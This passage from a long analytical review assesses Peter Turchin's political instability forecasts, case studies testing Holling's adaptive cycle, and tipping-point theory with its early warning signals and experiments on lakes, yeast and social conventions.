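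Ten years later, Turchin and Korotayev gave a different account, writing that the forecast was based on the PSI model and that counting the years since the last outbreak is not a reliable way to forecast. They treated the 50-year cycle as a separate process, outside the theory, that would make the unrest worse but not change the direction of the forecast.

Turchin has not abandoned the cycle, however. In *The 50-year Cycle of Political Violence Strikes Again* (2018), he wrote that it was one reason for his prediction, though elite conflict and falling living standards mattered more. He also wrote that the cycle can last from 40 to 60 years. Fortune (2024) still reported his view that violent outbreaks come every 50 years.

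Turchin published the details of his model in 2013, three years after the forecast, in "Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability". In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, Turchin (2020) recalls that he had a complete model by early 2010. The PSI curve in the 2020 assessment uses data up to 2011 and is a forecast only from 2012. By then Spain had seen mass protests in its city squares, England had had its worst riots in decades, and Occupy Wall Street had begun. There is no particular reason to doubt Turchin's recollection, but nobody else could check in 2010 what the model implied.

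The European half of the forecast was based on less analysis. Other researchers published a PSI model for Britain in 2017, well after the unrest had started. In December 2018, as rioters fought the police in Paris, Turchin wrote that he had not done the calculations for France.

### The 2020 assessment

Turchin and Korotayev used the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which compiles yearly counts of political events, partly from *The New York Times*. The archive counts a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against the government as a demonstration, and the use of physical force by more than 100 people as a riot. Turchin and Korotayev left out purges, revolutions and major government crises, which are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

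In the United States, demonstrations and riots both spiked in the late 1960s, fell and stayed low until 2010, and then rose about tenfold by 2018. Riots were more common than peaceful demonstrations in the 1960s, but after 2010 demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots. Britain followed a similar path, with riots about twice as frequent as demonstrations in the early 1980s but far less frequent in the 2010s. Unrest also rose in France, Italy and Spain after 2010.

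"Growing instability" accurately describes these figures, but the forecast set no threshold, so the phrase would also have fit a much smaller increase. The unrest that grew most was peaceful, while the historical cases behind the theory are mostly civil wars and revolutions.

The counts have weaknesses too. Turchin and Korotayev checked the American riot counts against Turchin's own database of political violence, and the broad trends matched. But the comparison ends in 2010, so it can't confirm the later rise. The archive also counts events regardless of size. A reader commenting on a post by Turchin (2020) noticed that the American line is flat around 2003, when hundreds of thousands of people marched against the invasion of Iraq. A shift from a few huge marches to many small ones would look like growing unrest.

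### How surprising was the rise?

Turchin and Korotayev scored the PSI against the outcome but did not score another forecasting model. They argue that the obvious alternative, extrapolating the trend, would have predicted the opposite. They also cite the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence had declined in the long and short run. If informed opinion in 2010 gave only a 25% chance that unrest would grow, and "likely" in the forecast means 80%, the forecast's success has a likelihood ratio of 3.2, which would raise a 10% belief in the theory to 26%. If we instead compare it with an uninformed forecaster who gave even odds, the ratio is 1.6 and the belief rises to 15%.

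Even odds may be too low, because unrest was close to its minimum in 2010 and had little room to fall, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s had just happened. The economists Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch later studied 20 advanced economies since 1870 and found that, in the years after financial crises, anti-government demonstrations roughly tripled and riots doubled. Nobody could have used this result in 2010, but the idea that deep recessions lead to protests was hardly new.

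The forecast's success doesn't show that the PSI is a better tool than counting years, which would have predicted the same reversal at least as well. Turchin and Korotayev write that peaceful periods usually last 25 to 50 years, and American unrest had been falling for about 40. If such periods are equally likely to end at any age between 25 and 50, one that has reached 40 is certain to end within ten years. Before the outcome was known, the economist Robin Hanson wrote on his blog Overcoming Bias that the 50-year pattern was enough to "mildly raise" his expectation of unrest, which seems about right for a pattern with three peaks and one gap.

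The PSI alone fits the recent American record poorly. By Turchin's account, every structural variable got worse between 1975 and 2015. Yet demonstrations and riots stayed low until 2010. The unrest of the late 1960s came when wages were high relative to GDP, federal debt was shrinking as a share of the economy, and most Americans trusted the government. Only the growing share of young people suggested that unrest was likely. Turchin can explain both the calm and the earlier unrest with the 50-year cycle, but then the forecast's date comes mainly from the cycle rather than the PSI.

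Turchin's explanation of the missing peak of 1820 makes this harder. In Live Science's *Will the US Really Experience a Violent Upheaval in 2020?* (2012), he says that wages and employment were excellent then, so there was no reason for violence. But they were also excellent in the late 1960s, when violence did break out. A defender could reply that pressure, as the product of three rising factors, builds slowly at first and then steeply. That may be true, but it doesn't let anyone predict whether violence will break out after 15 years of rising pressure or after 40.

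The rise was also strikingly similar across countries, whereas earlier peaks had come at different times, as Turchin and Korotayev note. Structural-demographic models are supposed to differ from country to country, so a simultaneous rise in five countries suggests a shared cause, such as the financial crisis, social media or protesters copying one another. Korotayev has co-written papers on a worldwide wave of unrest that followed the Arab Spring of 2011. The PSI leaves out influences from abroad.

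### Forecasts for the 2020s

Protest did not fade after 2018. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence and protest worldwide, counted more than 10,600 demonstrations in the United States between late May and late August 2020, about 95% of them peaceful. The Crowd Counting Consortium, an academic project, recorded over 2,000 American protests in February 2025, against 937 in February 2017. Neither count covers the quiet 2000s, so they can't measure the size of the rise, but they show that it wasn't brief. The evidence for Europe is more anecdotal. France had the yellow vest protests and the riots of 2023, and England had riots in 2024.

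Turchin made a much stricter forecast in January 2017, after several people had challenged him to give numbers. It relied on the database in Turchin (2012), *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010*, which contains 1,590 riots, lynchings and acts of terrorism that each killed at least one person. Turchin wrote in *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s* that the theory implied more than 100 such events in five years, and more than five deaths per million people. If violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025, he added, "SDT is wrong".

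Turchin (2026), in *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, reports that the latest five-year count "just exceeded 100 events" and calls the prediction fulfilled. He does not mention the second threshold, five deaths per million people. That would be about 1,700 deaths, or around 17 per event, and only two American mass shootings between 2020 and 2024, in Uvalde and Lewiston, killed at least 17 people. The death rate almost certainly fell far short of the threshold, and by the terms Turchin set in 2017 the theory failed. He had warned that a single large attack can distort the death rate and that modern medicine saves victims who would once have died. These are good reasons to prefer the event count, but he knew them when he set both thresholds.

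The threshold he passed was the easier one. The United States had about 106 million people in 1920 and over 330 million in 2020, so 100 events is a much lower rate per person now than it was then. A reader named Mike Alexander also pointed out under the 2017 post that most of the recent events in the database were rampage shootings. He compared the database with *Mother Jones* magazine's list of mass shootings and estimated that rampages alone were already running at about 70 every five years, up from about 30 in the previous two decades. Extending that trend would have put the total above 100.

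These shootings also fit the theory badly, because a theory about mass mobilisation should predict violence by crowds and organisations. In 2017 Turchin called violence between individuals crime and group-based violence political instability, and said that very different mechanisms drive the two. In 2026 he observed that individuals now instigate most of the violence in his database, and presented this as a new finding to explain. Clionadh Raleigh, the head of ACLED, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that recent American killings are sporadic acts by individuals and not a sign of organised partisan conflict. Kleinfeld (2026), in *Political Violence Overview 2026*, adds that most attackers now have mental health problems and mix ideas from left and right.

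The violence looks worse if one counts attacks rather than deaths, because the number of attacks can be the highest in decades while deaths remain few. The Stimson Center's *Is America Headed for Revolution?* (2025) describes a surge in extremist attacks, mostly by right-wing actors, and rising threats against public officials. Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades* (2026) cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies that attribute four deaths in 2025 to attacks by the extreme right or left. The Cato Institute argues from the small numbers that the threat is minor, but concedes that the murders of the Kennedys and Martin Luther King changed politics far more than three deaths normally would.

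Turchin's other forecasts for the decade are harder to score. In *Multipath Forecasting*, Turchin (2021) built a prototype that runs the theory forward many times, as weather forecasters do, to produce a set of scenarios. He fitted the parameters to American history from about 1800 to 2000, tested the model against the same period, and projected it beyond 2020 under different policies. The model's fit to that period is weak evidence because the parameters came from the same data, and a failed projection could always be explained by the government having chosen another policy.

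Turchin's book *End Times* (2023) described America as in a "revolutionary situation" that could end in revolution or reform. In 2025, after Donald Trump's return to office, he wrote in *A Chronicle of Revolution* that the outcome was now known and the United States was in a revolution. Because the book allowed for both outcomes, neither could count against it. Turchin has also begun to describe the 2010 forecast as a prediction about the 2020s, although the letter said "the next decade" and the 2020 assessment tested the forecast against 2010–20. The two descriptions are compatible if unrest grows for ten years and then peaks, but together they give the forecast a 20-year window.

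### Twenty past crises

Turchin and Korotayev treat the 2010 forecast as only a supplement to the theory's retrodictions. They list about 20 crises that researchers have studied in detail, including the fall of the Roman Republic, the Wars of the Roses, the collapse of Ming China and the Russian Revolution. They concede that Goldstone's early tests were partly circular, because he had used some of the same data to build the theory, but most later studies used new data. They also argue that the theory explains some crises better than the simple Malthusian theory, in which overpopulation causes poverty and poverty causes collapse. For example, they say elite competition can explain when Russia's Time of Troubles began and ended around 1600, while the Malthusian theory cannot.

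However, nearly everything on the list is a crisis, so it doesn't show how often pressure was high in quiet periods. If pressure was high before all 20 but also in half of all quiet periods, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. High pressure would be stronger evidence if it were rare in quiet times. Supporters have begun to study societies that escaped collapse despite high pressure. *Crises Averted* (2025), by Daniel Hoyer and colleagues, examines such societies, including early republican Rome and nineteenth-century England and Russia, and credits their reforms. This could be right, but unless someone defines beforehand what qualifies as sufficient reform, the theory can count revolutions after high pressure as support without counting periods of calm against it.

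At least one of Turchin's retrodictions may not fit his own data. In Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk writes that Turchin's model implies rising unrest in four northern American states in the 1850s and 1860s, but that Turchin's counts of riots there peak around 1825–35 and then drop quickly. Riots in four states are a narrow measure of unrest for a period that ended in civil war, but they are the measure Turchin chose.

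### The dispute over elite overproduction

Mounk mainly criticises the claims about elite overproduction, which Turchin and Korotayev call the most important driver of instability. He accepts that thwarted ambition can destabilise a country. In 1960 South Korea's law schools produced about 18 times as many graduates as the profession could absorb, and the political scientist Samuel Huntington had explained the danger by 1968. But Mounk denies that the United States is in that position, and argues that Turchin switches between two meanings of "elite".

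If "elites" means people with high incomes or degrees, elite overproduction is hard to find. Households headed by someone with a bachelor's degree have a median income of $117,600, compared with $80,610 for all households. About 5% of recent graduates are unemployed, and graduates are no more likely than they were 30 years ago to hold a job that doesn't need a degree. If "elites" means people in rare positions, such as senators, professors and famous actors, there have always been too many applicants. New history PhDs outnumbered the jobs advertised for them about as badly in the 1970s as they do now. Mounk adds that leaders of the populist right such as Steve Bannon have little in common with an unemployed historian, and that most of Trump's new voters are working class.

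Turchin could also use a third meaning, which survives this criticism better. He cites the economist Edward Wolff's finding that the number of American households worth at least $10 million, after inflation, grew tenfold in four decades, while the number of Senate seats and governorships did not grow. Trump was a rich outsider competing for office, so he fits this version much better than a frustrated academic would. One could also check its predictions that rich people should be seeking office in growing numbers and that their rivalries should precede unrest.

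Turchin's *Age of Discord II* measures elite overproduction differently, by the largest fortunes relative to the median income, the cost of elite education, and polarisation in Congress. The three moved together between 1780 and 2010. Polarisation is a poor choice because it is close to the political conflict that the theory is meant to explain. The PSI infers elite numbers from wages and uses none of the three. With this many definitions, a historian can find surplus elites in almost any troubled period, as Francis Fukuyama also complains in a review that Mounk quotes. The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when *Le Monde* published an article on French sociologists' objections. Turchin includes the article in his list of *Work on Political Instability*.

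### A rival model and the next test

Zeng, Blank and Schroeder, in *Using AI to model future societal instability* (2025), offer a competing model to Turchin's, in which they expect instability to come from ageing. As the share of people aged 15 to 64 falls, tax revenue weakens while spending on pensions and health care grows. Between 2010 and 2050 they expect that share to fall by about 15 percentage points in China, about four in the United States, and about two in Sweden and India. They therefore forecast a fiscal crisis in China, stability in Sweden, and gradual tension elsewhere.

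China is a useful case for comparing the two theories because their predictions differ. University enrolment there is rising steeply, so Turchin's theory should predict severe unrest caused by surplus graduates, unless repression prevents it. Zeng and colleagues expect trouble from pensions instead, and point out that groups with high status and low pay have long existed without causing instability.

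But they did not check either model's predictions against actual outcomes. They gave their data to Claude, Anthropic's language model, asked it to predict government revenue and spending to 2050, and reported that its answer overlapped with theirs. This did not test Turchin's theory, because the prompt contained nothing about elites, and the prompt showed India's working-age share rising when their own data showed it falling. Turchin also uses "instability" to mean sudden breakdowns, while they use it to mean slow political shifts, so both predictions could be right about the same country.

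Turchin's own group may provide a real test. In February 2026 he announced that it would adapt the theory to twelve more countries and publish a forecast for each. Twelve forecasts could test the theory better than one success, especially if some cover countries where the PSI is low but the last outbreak was about 50 years ago, because there the model predicts calm while a 50-year cycle predicts unrest. The forecasts would need probabilities, a fixed measure of unrest and a threshold, and someone outside the group to score them.

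## Case studies that test the adaptive cycle

Holling proposed the adaptive cycle in 1986. Unlike the Political Stress Indicator, it has no numerical index, and it doesn't specify when changes will happen, so researchers can test it only by checking whether a particular forest, fishery or farming region changed in the way he described. Many have applied the cycle to such systems, but few have tested whether it describes them correctly.

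### A forest in four phases

The usual example is a forest. Walker, Gunderson and colleagues (2006), in *A Handful of Heuristics and Some Propositions for Understanding Resilience*, describe the phases in general terms, and a northern forest recovering from a fire would go through them like this:

1. In the growth phase, pioneer plants colonise the bare ground. They have plenty of light, space and nutrients, and storm damage soon grows back.
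2. In the conservation phase, taller and slower-growing trees take over. Growth slows, living wood holds most of the nutrients, and dead wood piles up on the ground.
3. Release comes when a fire or an insect outbreak meets that store of fuel or food. Trees that took a century to grow die within days or a few years, and their nutrients return to the soil.
4. In reorganisation, new seeds arrive and the soil captures some of the nutrients. Rainfall and the mix of seeds help to determine whether the same kind of forest returns.

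Holling studied the spruce budworm, a caterpillar, in eastern Canada. In a young forest, birds eat enough caterpillars to keep their numbers low. As the trees grow, the caterpillars spread over far more foliage and the birds find fewer of them. After several decades the birds can no longer control them, and the caterpillars multiply and kill most of the mature firs. Caterpillar numbers change over months, but the timing of an outbreak depends on foliage that changes over decades.

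Three properties of a system change through the adaptive cycle. Potential is the stock of resources and options for future change, such as biomass, nutrients and species. Connectedness is how much relationships inside the system, rather than outside conditions, control its parts. Resilience is the size of the disturbance that the system can absorb without shifting into a different regime. According to *The adaptive cycle* (Sundstrom and Allen, 2019), potential and connectedness rise as a system moves from growth to conservation, while resilience shrinks because disturbances spread more easily through a tightly connected system.

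The nested cycles of a panarchy differ greatly in speed. Pine needles turn over in a few years, patches of forest over decades, and the boreal forest as a whole far more slowly. Large, slow cycles provide "memory", such as the seed bank that lets a burnt patch grow back as the same forest, or the organisations and institutions of a society. Small cycles can also "revolt". If every patch is the same age, they all become vulnerable together, and a fire or pest can cross the whole landscape.

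### What it predicts if taken literally

Read literally, the theory predicts that a system will pass through the phases in order, that its resilience will fall before a release, and that slow variables, like the foliage in the budworm's forest, will control its resilience.

Walker and colleagues, including Lance Gunderson, who co-edited *Panarchy* (2002) with Holling, had given up much of the first prediction by 2006. They list systems that skip release (a bog that gradually becomes a forest), systems that skip conservation (a vigorous young forest destroyed by a hurricane), and systems in which a new shock interrupts reorganisation. Others stay between growth and conservation for long periods. The literal cycle allows four of the 12 possible moves between the four phases. The version with exceptions allows about seven, and also allows a system to stay where it is.

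They also weakened the third prediction by proposing that slow variables control ecological resilience but either fast or slow variables control social resilience. The claim about social resilience allows for both kinds of variable, so no society could contradict it.

### Five collapses in Zimbabwe and Australia

Abel, Cumming and Anderies (2006), in *Collapse and Reorganization in Social-Ecological Systems*, compared the theory with the history of four systems in two dry regions, the South East Lowveld of Zimbabwe and western New South Wales. They counted a release when a system lost so much capital that it had to rebuild that capital or bring it in from outside. Capital included livestock, soils, skills, social networks, equipment and money. The four systems went through five releases.

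| System | What happened | Late conservation phase before? | Resilience falling before? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zimbabwean cattle ranches | Drought in 1991–92 forced owners to sell their herds, and ranches turned to wildlife | Yes | Yes |
| Zimbabwean wildlife ranches | The government resettled 300 farming families there after 2001 | No | No |
| Aboriginal society, nineteenth century | Epidemics, then settlers took the land | Probably not | No |
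| Aboriginal society, 1930s | Smaller sheep stations and the Depression led to evictions | No evidence | Yes |
| New South Wales sheep farming | Drought in 1895–1902 and a crash in wool prices | No | Yes |

Only one of the five releases followed a late conservation phase. According to the theory, systems spend most of their time in growth and conservation, so shocks striking at random might have followed that phase just as often. Resilience had fallen before three of the five releases. If resilience is falling half the time, chance alone would produce three or more such cases out of five with 50% probability.

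The prediction about slow variables held up best. Abel and colleagues found gradual outside changes, such as population growth, spreading shrubs and worsening terms of trade for beef, behind every release except perhaps the epidemics. But this prediction was the easiest to satisfy. Because they chose systems that had undergone major changes, their sample has the same weakness as Turchin's list of past crises. In New South Wales, drought and low wool prices coincided several times after 1902, but sheep farming did not collapse again, which suggests that such pressures don't always end in collapse. Abel and colleagues credit government support and new watering points, which opened up more land for grazing.

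They also needed hindsight to identify the phases. They put the sheep industry of the 1890s in the growth phase because of how it developed later. But an observer in 1895 would have seen more sheep than the region has carried since, heavy debts, and damaged land around the water sources, which looks a lot like the late conservation phase. They acknowledge that their graphs of each kind of capital rest on their own "opinions and interpretations of history", and warn that other researchers could have reached different explanations.

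They concluded that the adaptive cycle "is not predictive", and that explaining a particular collapse requires theories from politics, economics and other disciplines. In the resettlement scheme, for example, each family received 157 hectares in a region where a household needs about 500 to live without outside help. The government could have seen the danger by comparing those two figures, without any theory of cycles.

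The cycle was more useful for directing attention to recovery, which Abel and colleagues think other theories of collapse neglect. Outside money, laws or political support was critical in three of the five cases. The Zimbabwean settlers got little support, and their scheme failed. The first Aboriginal recovery succeeded without it, because the gold rush of 1851 drew workers away from the sheep stations, so station owners needed Aboriginal labour. Abel and colleagues drew practical advice from these cases, such as ending subsidies once a system can organise itself. The advice may be good even if the cycle's phases don't come in order.

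### Attempts to measure the cycle

Sundstrom and Allen make the boldest case for the theory. They argue that growth, collapse and renewal should appear in every complex adaptive system, because systems that take in energy build up structure until a disturbance can spread through it. Most of their support comes from computer models and parallels with companies and ancient states. They concede a "lack of empirical evidence demonstrating adaptive cycles in real data" and cite two exceptions.

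*Quantifying the Adaptive Cycle* (Angeler, Allen and colleagues, 2015) studied microscopic algae at two sites in the Baltic Sea from 1994 to 2011. The algae bloom in spring, die back as nutrients run out, and bloom again in summer with different species. The study tested the predictions that the two blooms would differ, that each would follow the same course every year, and that their species would change over the long term. The data supported all three.

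This was a proper statistical test, but Angeler and colleagues took their predictions from existing studies of seasonal succession. Ordinary plankton ecology therefore predicts the same results, so the likelihood ratio between it and the adaptive cycle is close to 1. They did not test whether resilience fell before each bloom collapsed, which would have been more informative.

zu Castell and Schrenk (2020), in *Computing the adaptive cycle*, tried to measure all three properties in any system with data over time. They began with transfer entropy, which measures how much the past of one variable helps to predict the next value of another, beyond what that variable's own past reveals. The significant links form a network, from which they calculated

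potential = −Σ t·log(t/T)

connectedness = Σ t·log(t·T/(out·in))

where t is the transfer along one link, T is the total of all transfers, "out" is everything that the link's source sends, and "in" is everything that its target receives. Resilience is roughly the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of a matrix describing the shape of the network, divided by the strongest single transfer.

They applied this to a simulation of evolving organisms, the economies of Germany, Greece and Italy, and a plot of Kansas prairie, and reported cyclic behaviour in all of them. In the simulation, connectedness peaked when resilience dropped, as the theory predicts. But the formulas produce part of this pattern. If every transfer doubles and nothing else changes, connectedness doubles and resilience halves.

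The real data were also limited. The Kansas network had 39 plant species, which makes 1,482 possible links. Zu Castell and Schrenk estimated each link from six yearly measurements, which they interpolated to 18, and accepted links at the 5% significance level. Even with independent data, about 74 links would pass that test by chance.

The economic results are harder to accept. The method put Germany in a release phase in 2010–11, when its economy was growing by about 4% a year. It put Greece in growth and conservation from 2011 to 2013, when output was shrinking and unemployment passed 25%. Zu Castell and Schrenk suggest that the European rescue programmes stabilised the Greek economy. Even if they did, a method that classifies a boom as release and a depression as growth is not measuring what most people mean by those words. In Kansas, the plant community broke down a year before a planned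 burn, and zu Castell and Schrenk attributed the breakdown to drought. They also could not confirm that release and reorganisation are generally shorter than the other two phases.

Researchers disagree about how resilience should change during the adaptive cycle. Sundstrom and Allen have it shrinking before release, while zu Castell and Schrenk treat a rise in resilience as a sign that release is under way. *Adapting the adaptive cycle* (Burkhard, Fath and Müller, 2011), which derives hypotheses about a temperate forest after a fire, redraws the loop so that resilience no longer rises at the end of release. Abel and colleagues at one point describe resilience as growing through conservation and peaking at release, but they tested for a decline. A test of resilience means little until researchers specify which direction they expect it to move. Ecologists can estimate resilience more directly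 from how slowly a system recovers from small shocks, a method that the next section examines.

### Metaphor, heuristic or theory

By 2014 even advocates of panarchy acknowledged that most uses of it were descriptive, and they proposed hypotheses for others to test. Not much changed after that. *Fourteen propositions for resilience, fourteen years later* (MathisonSlee, Lade and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 627 publications that cited the 2006 paper by Walker and colleagues. Only 21 mentioned its proposition about variations in the cycle, and most of those used the phases as a heuristic. Almost nobody questioned whether the cycle suited their field. One archaeological study did, because the periods it examined were too blurred to separate the phases.

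*The adaptive cycles of woodlands, croplands, rangelands, and fisheries* (2024) reviews 112 studies and finds that researchers largely applied the theory "in haphazard ways", with no procedure to stop them from manipulating data to fit the expected path. It warns that managers can receive bad advice as a result, and offers a seven-step procedure to make applications more transparent and reliable.

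Such a procedure would be most useful if it removed hindsight. Researchers could give assessors the records of New South Wales up to 1890, mixed with records of similar regions that did not collapse, and ask them to name each region's phase and estimate the probability of a release within ten years. If the assessors did better than people who saw the same records but had never heard of the adaptive cycle, the theory would have passed a test that none of these studies included.

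Until then, the dispute over the cycle's status is partly about how much its supporters want to claim. Walker and colleagues call it a heuristic and describe their propositions as too loosely defined to be formal hypotheses. Sundstrom and Allen say that adaptive cycles are "real dynamics of real systems". The 2024 review recommends treating the theory as a set of hypotheses that could be proved wrong. The evidence best supports calling the cycle a heuristic. Forests burn and regrow, but the studies above give little reason to believe that the same cycle governs farming regions or national economies.

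### Foretelling the collapse of a society

Holling applied the cycle to the whole world in *From Complex Regions to Complex Worlds* (2004). He wrote that global changes, such as the internet, climate change, and economic and geopolitical shifts, suggested we were in a "back loop", the theory's name for release and reorganisation together. He said the way to approach such a period was "not to predict" but to experiment. Kloor (2009), in *Are You Ready*, a post on *Discover* magazine's website, quotes a stronger statement that Holling made before the financial crisis: "some kind of systemic breakdown is now almost certain". IIASA, the institute where Marchetti had worked, published an article saying that the world seemed to be heading for a major transformation, but that a back loop usually ends in renewal and only rarely in collapse.

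None of these statements gives a date, and "some kind of systemic breakdown" is so broad that the 2008 crisis is only weak evidence for it. The 2004 claim looks weaker under the definition that Abel and colleagues used, a loss of capital large enough to require rebuilding. A release should be fast, but world output per person has grown by more than a third since 2004, with only brief falls in 2009 and 2020. A defender could answer that the world economy is the wrong scale, or that the release is political. Because a panarchy contains many cycles at once, some part of it is nearly always in release, and a defender can cite that part as support.

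Walker and colleagues, who know the theory well, thought it unclear whether societies have attractors, as ecosystems do. Attractors are states that a system moves towards and then tends to stay in. Anyone who uses the adaptive cycle to predict a society's collapse is therefore assuming a similarity between ecosystems and societies that these researchers considered an open question.

Forecasts for single regions are more modest. In *Panarchy to explore land use*, Lagneaux, Callo-Concha and colleagues (2024) use the adaptive cycle to interpret two centuries of extractive activity in the Peruvian Amazon. They hypothesise that agriculture will come to dominate there, but their abstract gives no year.

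Abel and colleagues came closest to a checkable forecast. In 2006 they judged that sheep farming in western New South Wales was in late conservation and that a regional release "may be impending". They reasoned that costs were rising, competition from artificial fibres was pushing wool prices down, and farmers had no unwatered land left to open up. But Australian wool prices had more than doubled by 2018. The region then had a severe drought, and many landholders now also earn money from goats and carbon credits, but there appears to have been no collapse like that of 1895–1902. Because Abel and colleagues gave no year and said only "may", their forecast can't be scored as a miss.

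## Tipping points in experiments, warning signals and dated forecasts

A system's speed of recovery from small shocks is easier to measure than its phase in the adaptive cycle. The idea of measuring recovery speed comes from the mathematics of tipping points, which scientists have tested on lakes, yeast and strangers playing an online game. Some have also used it to forecast when an ocean current will collapse.

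### How a system tips

A system with a tipping point behaves like a ball in a landscape with two valleys and a ridge between them. The ball's position is the state of the system, such as how murky a lake is, and each valley is a state in which the system tends to stay. After a small push, the ball rolls back. If farms leak a little more fertiliser into the lake every year, the landscape slowly tilts and the ball's valley gets shallower until it merges with the ridge, and the ball rolls into the other valley.

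A simple equation behaves this way:

dx/dt = x − x³ + c

Here x is the state and c is the outside condition. When c is 0, the stable states are x = −1 and x = 1, with the ridge at 0. If the system starts at −1 and c slowly rises, the lower stable state shifts upward until it meets the ridge at x = −0.58, when c = 0.385. Both then disappear, and the system moves to the only stable state left, at x = 1.15. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

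Lowering c slightly does not undo the jump, because the system stays in its new valley until c falls to −0.385. Because of this gap, called hysteresis, a lake that has turned murky may clear only when it receives far less fertiliser than it did just before it tipped.

Change can be large or fast without a tipping point. If a lake becomes twice as murky when the fertiliser doubles, and clears again when the fertiliser halves, it has responded in proportion. A technology that follows a logistic curve can take over a market within a decade, but the logistic model has no threshold, because any starting share, however small, grows.

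Scientists disagree about whether a regime shift requires hysteresis. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, argue that hysteresis is sufficient but not necessary, since a smooth change can also last longer than a human lifetime. Some climate scientists do require it, and they now question whether summer Arctic sea ice, once a standard example of a tipping point, has one.

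### Critical slowing down

As the valley flattens, the ball takes longer to roll back. In the equation, a small disturbance shrinks at the rate r = 3x² − 1, where x is the current stable state. This recovery rate falls to zero at the fold.

Slower recovery shows up in ordinary data because small shocks hit real systems all the time. As recovery slows, the effects of these shocks last longer and accumulate, so the variance rises. Each reading also becomes more like the previous one, so the autocorrelation rises towards 1. For random shocks of constant strength σ and a recovery rate r, the variance is σ²/(2r), and the correlation between readings one unit of time apart is e^(−r).

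| Condition c | Stable state | Recovery rate r | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance, relative to c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 2.00 | 0.3 | 0.14 | 1.0 |
| 0.20 | −0.88 | 1.32 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 1.5 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.86 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| 0.35 | −0.71 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 0.59 | 3.8 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 10.5 |

At c = 0.35 the system is 91% of the way to the fold, but its state has moved by only 0.29, and the jump at the fold is more than six times as large. Someone watching only the state would see little cause for alarm, although the variance has nearly quadrupled.

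The same arithmetic can be used to forecast when the system will tip. Close to the fold, r² falls in a straight line as c rises, so if c rises steadily over time, a forecaster can extend the line to zero and read off the date. A line through the values of r² at c = 0.30 and c = 0.35 puts the fold at c = 0.381, which is nearly right. A line through the values at c = 0 and c = 0.20 puts it at 0.353, so a forecaster at c = 0.20 would underestimate the time remaining by about 17%. This error arises even with perfect data, because r² does not fall in a straight line far from the fold.

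### Tipping without warning

A system can also cross the ridge while its valley still exists, and its recovery need not slow down beforehand. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) distinguishes two ways this happens. In noise-induced tipping, a large random shock throws the ball over the ridge. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change so quickly that the valley moves away before the ball can follow.

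*Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) tested the usual early warning indicators on a simple model of the Atlantic circulation. They were of little use when the model tipped because conditions changed too quickly, since variance also rose in runs that did not tip. Variance and autocorrelation can also give false alarms in a stable system, because they can rise when the shocks themselves grow stronger or last longer.

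Tests on past climate have given mixed results. In 2010 Peter Ditlevsen and Sigfús Johnsen searched a Greenland ice core for slowing down before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age. They found none and concluded that random fluctuations had probably set off the warmings, which would make them almost impossible to predict. *Early warning signals of the termination of the African Humid Period(s)* reports that the climate flickered between wet and dry more than a thousand years before north Africa dried out.

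Findings like the African one are weaker than they look, because researchers already knew that the transition had happened. In 2012, the ecologists Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings simulated systems that tipped purely by chance and kept only the runs that had tipped. In those runs, the standard indicators gave too many false positives. Turchin's list of past crises has the same selection problem.

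### Lakes and yeast

Experiments avoid this bias because researchers cause the transition themselves and can watch a second system they leave alone. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues did this with two neighbouring lakes in Michigan. From 2008 they gradually added largemouth bass to one, where small fish had dominated, until the bass reorganised the food web. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

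Michael Pace and colleagues published a stricter test in 2017, in which they set their stopping rule in advance. They added nutrients to two lakes to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria and left a third alone. In one of the two, the rule was to stop adding nutrients as soon as variance and autocorrelation passed set limits. After they stopped, the algae soon fell back to about the level of the untouched lake, while the lake that kept receiving nutrients had a large bloom. This is good evidence that the signals can come early enough to act on, although the experiment involved only one lake of each kind, and stopping the nutrients at an arbitrary moment before the bloom might also let a lake recover.

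Laboratory populations allow many more repetitions. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls and share the product, so a population that is too sparse starves. Lei Dai and colleagues diluted yeast cultures into fresh medium every day, varying the amount of dilution. They mapped the stable population size and the critical size below which cultures died out, and showed that the two met in a fold. Near the fold, fluctuations in population size grew larger and lasted longer, as the theory predicts.

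In each of these experiments the researchers knew what was pushing the system, pushed it slowly and measured it often. The results show that the mechanism is real, but not how often it operates outside controlled conditions.

### Social conventions

The sociologist Damon Centola and three colleagues published the best-known tipping-point experiment on people in *Science* in 2018. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the computer paired players at random and showed both the same face, and each typed a name for it. The players earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

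The researchers then added confederates who always proposed a different name, and varied the size of this committed minority between about 15% and 35% of the group. Only minorities of 25% or more changed the convention, with between 72% and 100% of the other players adopting the new name. In one case a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

The experiment shows that a social threshold can exist, but the threshold is not always 25%. Centola and colleagues expected the critical share to vary with the setting, and in their model it depends on the size of the group and how many past interactions people remember. The result also came from a setting where players had no attachment to either name, gained from agreeing on any name, and faced confederates who never gave in.

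Two later experiments relaxed some of these conditions. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) gradually changed the players' preferences until the group's norm no longer suited them. A threshold model correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the norm. Many groups kept a harmful norm. This happened even when the players chose the penalty for not conforming, because they set it too high. The prediction was so accurate partly because the experimenters had set the rewards and knew what everyone stood to gain, which someone forecasting a real change in norms would have to estimate.

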